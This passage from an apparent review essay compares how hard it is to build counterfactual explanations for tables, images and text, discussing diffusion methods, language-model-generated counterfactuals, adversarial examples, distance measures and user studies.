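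A strong generator creates new problems. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that existing diffusion methods are fragile because they rely on classifiers that work on noisy images. *MaskDiME* gives the classifier an estimate of the clean image instead, but *FiRe* argues that errors in such estimates can make the gradients unstable.

The generator and the classifier can also push in conflicting directions. Suppose the generator moves an image's latent point in the direction (1, 0) while the classifier pushes it in the direction (−0.25, 1). The first component of the classifier's push opposes the generator. *CLEAR* keeps the second component and weakens the first according to how strongly the two directions conflict, here from −0.25 to about −0.13. Keeping the full push can distort the image, but removing the opposing component can leave the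 decision unchanged.

Autoencoders also alter parts of an image that should stay the same, much as they make tiny, unnecessary changes to incomes in tables. Zeng and colleagues solve this by restoring the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region.

Results from Mayne and colleagues are discouraging for using language models to fill the gap for tables, even though these models can process a row as a sentence and interpret values such as "married". When they asked seven models for a counterfactual, the new row almost always changed the model's prediction, but it was the nearest such row only 2.9% of the time. In 46% of cases where OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

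Asking for the smallest possible change produced the opposite error. On the income table, the share of edited rows that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%, because most edits were now too small. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, although more capable models in the study had no clear advantage. The models also had to answer without testing their suggestions. A loop like the one in *iFlip*, which checks each attempt with the classifier, would at least catch the edits that fail. None of the three tables had a nominal column with more than two categories, so the study doesn't show how well language models choose among several options, such as occupations.

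### What a viewer can see

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* contains two examples that illustrate the claim that bad counterfactuals are easier to spot in images than in table rows. In the first, a program changes a handwritten 5 until the classifier labels it a 3. The result still looks like a 5 with a few odd marks, and anyone can see that it is a poor 3. In the second, a program raises a house's predicted value above £500,000 by adding bedrooms without changing the floor area. The new row looks ordinary, and a reader has to know how large houses in that price range usually are to find the fault.

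But a picture can also be wrong in a way that no viewer can see. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In images, the change can be so slight that the two pictures look identical. DeepFool, one method for finding these perturbations, searches for the smallest change that alters an image's classification. Wachter and colleagues call such a change "a counterfactual by a different name". Their own search would accept it as valid and very close, although a viewer would learn nothing from it.

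Wachter and colleagues thought this happened because the altered images lie just outside the space of real images. They concluded in 2017 that researchers needed to learn more about that space before relying on counterfactual explanations for natural images, so they considered tables the easier case at the time.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) distinguishes the two ideas, although both can come from the same optimisation problem. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, and the classifier may well classify it correctly. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but it doesn't have to be the closest input that is. The distinction also applies to tables. If a loan applicant learns that they would have been approved with a higher salary and one fewer loan, they have received a counterfactual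 explanation. An applicant who gets the loan by listing two pets they don't own has used an adversarial example.

Generative models have since dealt with much of the problem for images, because they keep the search close to pictures that look real. A common score called FID compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower is better. For smiles, it fell from 18.1 with DiME, the first diffusion method for this purpose, to 2.18 with *CLEAR*. These tests cover faces and a few pairs of animals, such as cougars and cheetahs, so they don't establish similar progress for medical scans. Requiring pictures to look real can also hide a classifier's weakness. Freiesleben shows a handwritten 0 that a classifier reads as a 5 because of some scattered dots, and a method that only returns natural-looking digits would never reveal this.

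People comparing an original with an altered version notice changes more easily in a table row than in a photograph. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same attack to a photograph of a koala and to a patient's record in a diabetes table. The koala looked the same afterwards, but the changed numbers in the record were easy to spot. Readers can still miss that a visible change is implausible, as with the extra bedrooms in the house example.

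Changes are easiest to see in tables, which matters a great deal in an explanation. Each changed cell also has a column name, so the reader knows what it means. For images, Guo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for scattering edits across the picture, which makes it hard to tell which edits explain the decision. Text falls between the two, because a reader can compare two versions word by word, but a thorough rewrite may leave few words to match.

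Programs can also check tables more easily than images. One line of code can count the changed columns, and another can find a row that lists a husband as never married. To check whether an altered photograph still shows the same person, researchers need another neural network, which can also make mistakes.

### Facts about a person

A counterfactual that changes an applicant's salary must suggest one the applicant could earn, while an image edited to add a smile only has to look right. For attacks on tables that are meant to go unnoticed, He and colleagues require that certain columns stay fixed, values stay within realistic ranges, and linked columns agree. The same rules apply to counterfactuals used as advice. Jiang and colleagues treat counterfactuals for tables as suggestions for someone to act on, and they let that person state which changes are possible.

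The main objection is that the requirement for changes a person could make comes from how people use the explanation, not from the format of the data. In one image task, a classifier looks at pictures of streets and decides whether a car should drive on or slow down. A driver can't act on a version of the street with different traffic, but an engineer can learn from it what the classifier responds to. Changes to a table of tumour cell measurements are no easier to act on. An auditor looking for racial bias in a table also doesn't need a change that anyone could make.

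Text can also state facts about a person. If a classifier screens job applications, replacing "bachelor's degree" with "master's degree" in a covering letter produces a realistic sentence, but the applicant still has only a bachelor's. They could, however, quickly rewrite a vague paragraph about their experience. A program generating counterfactuals would have to distinguish edits to the wording from edits to the facts, and nothing in the text marks the difference. In a table, the degree has its own column, so a rule can stop the program from changing it.

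For most text and image tasks in this research, it doesn't matter whether a person could bring about the change. Studies of text sometimes ask about this anyway. Wang and colleagues had three people rate edited news articles partly on feasibility, meaning whether the changes were practical and actionable, although someone reading about a football match has no way to turn it into business news.

### A default distance

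He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, argue that tables lack an intuitive measure of similarity. They point out that changing a one-hot encoded category always moves a row by the same large distance, which a numerical change rarely matches. A program that limits distance must therefore either forbid most category changes or allow very large numerical changes.

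Pixels all have the same unit, so their changes can be added up without conversion, but the total often doesn't match how different the images look to people. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change nearly every value in it while the picture looks the same. Turning a frown into a smile can require changing only about 5% of the pixels. Freiesleben says the main difficulty in making counterfactuals for images of digits is finding a meaningful notion of similarity. Guo and colleagues therefore supplement pixel differences with a perceptual loss, which compares the structure and appearance of the two images.

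Counting edited words has the same weakness. Adding "not" to "this film is good" reverses the meaning with one edit, while changing it to "this movie is great" takes two edits and hardly changes the meaning. Wang and colleagues instead use a language model to convert the original and edited texts into lists of numbers, then measure the angle between them.

Mayne and colleagues measured changes with both table and text distances, because each of their rows was also a short text. For the house price table, they calculated how much farther one model's counterfactuals were from the original than they needed to be, as a share of the largest distance in the data. Three table distances, including Gower distance and Wachter and colleagues' L1 distance with the MAD, gave 10% to 14%, while the text distance gave 58%. The default text distance is evidently not a safe substitute for a table distance,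 at least for sentences that differ mainly in their numbers.

That result also suggests that the problem with tables comes from mixing quantities and categories. The three table distances roughly agreed on the house price data, where all four columns are numerical. For the loan applicant, whose record includes categories, the choice of formula changed which counterfactual was nearest. The default distance for images is poor, but researchers can improve it once, with a perceptual measure that works for many kinds of picture. For a table with both quantities and categories, they have to decide again how much a change in one column counts relative to a change in another whenever the columns change.

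### Which kind of data is harder

Whether tables are harder than images and text has a different answer for each aspect of the problem. For search, realism and checking, the answer also depends on what the program or the reader has to do.

| Respect | Harder kind of data | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search in small steps | tables and text | no values exist between two categories or two words |
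| Search for a provably nearest result | images and text | they have far more possible inputs than most tables |
| Distance | tables | quantities and categories share no unit |
| Realism learned from examples | tables | most tables need a newly trained model |
| Realism guaranteed by rules | images and text | they have no named columns to which a rule can refer |
| Checking whether a result is possible | tables | a reader needs to know which values go together |
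| Checking what has changed | images | changes can be invisible or spread across the picture |
| Action | tables about people | someone may try to follow the advice |

The claim that tables are harder is therefore most convincing for methods developed for images and then adapted to tables. These methods need gradients, a trained generator and a single distance measure, all of which are difficult to obtain for tables with categories. The claim is much less convincing for methods that use features images lack, such as a small number of columns, finite lists of categories and names that show what each value means. For a small table and a simple model, a solver can find the nearest row that obeys a set of rules and prove that it is the nearest, and no method for photographs or free text can do anything comparable.

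Text is hard to place when ranking images, text and tables by difficulty. It is as discrete as a table's categories and has far more possible combinations, yet language models now handle some tasks almost perfectly. This suggests that a good generator can matter more than continuity, and that the second of the five premises is the strongest. Better models for tables could also overturn that premise more easily than the other four.

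### Studies that cover more than one kind of data

No study appears to have compared tables, images and text using matched tasks and the same measures. Researchers mostly work with one kind of data. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) uses the type of data as one of three ways to classify the field. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) compares five methods on two text datasets. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers many kinds of explanation, 35 papers used tables, 27 used images and 4 used text. Apart from those using patient records collected over time, only two papers combined different types of data.

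Hase and Bansal came closest to answering this question, by testing people on both text and a table. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, who learned to predict how a classifier would label film reviews or rows from the Adult data. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations.

One of the five kinds of explanation resembled a counterfactual. The program searched for altered inputs that changed the classifier's decision, chose the one with the fewest edited words or columns, and showed the steps that led to it. After students saw these explanations, their accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points for the reviews and rose by 5.3 points for the table. Neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error were about 13 and 10 points, so the difference between text and table could easily be due to chance.

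Even without explanations, the students correctly predicted the classifier's output for 71% of the rows and 63% of the reviews. This might mean models of tables are easier to follow, but guessing someone's income from their education and job is also a different task from judging the tone of a review.

A fairer test would present the same facts as table rows and as sentences. Mayne and colleagues already have the materials, since each of their 1,600 houses exists in both forms, but they gave the language models only the sentences. Showing half the participants the rows and half the sentences, with the same classifier and counterfactuals, would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject matter. The table would also need a categorical column, such as heating type or neighbourhood, because its current columns contain only numbers.
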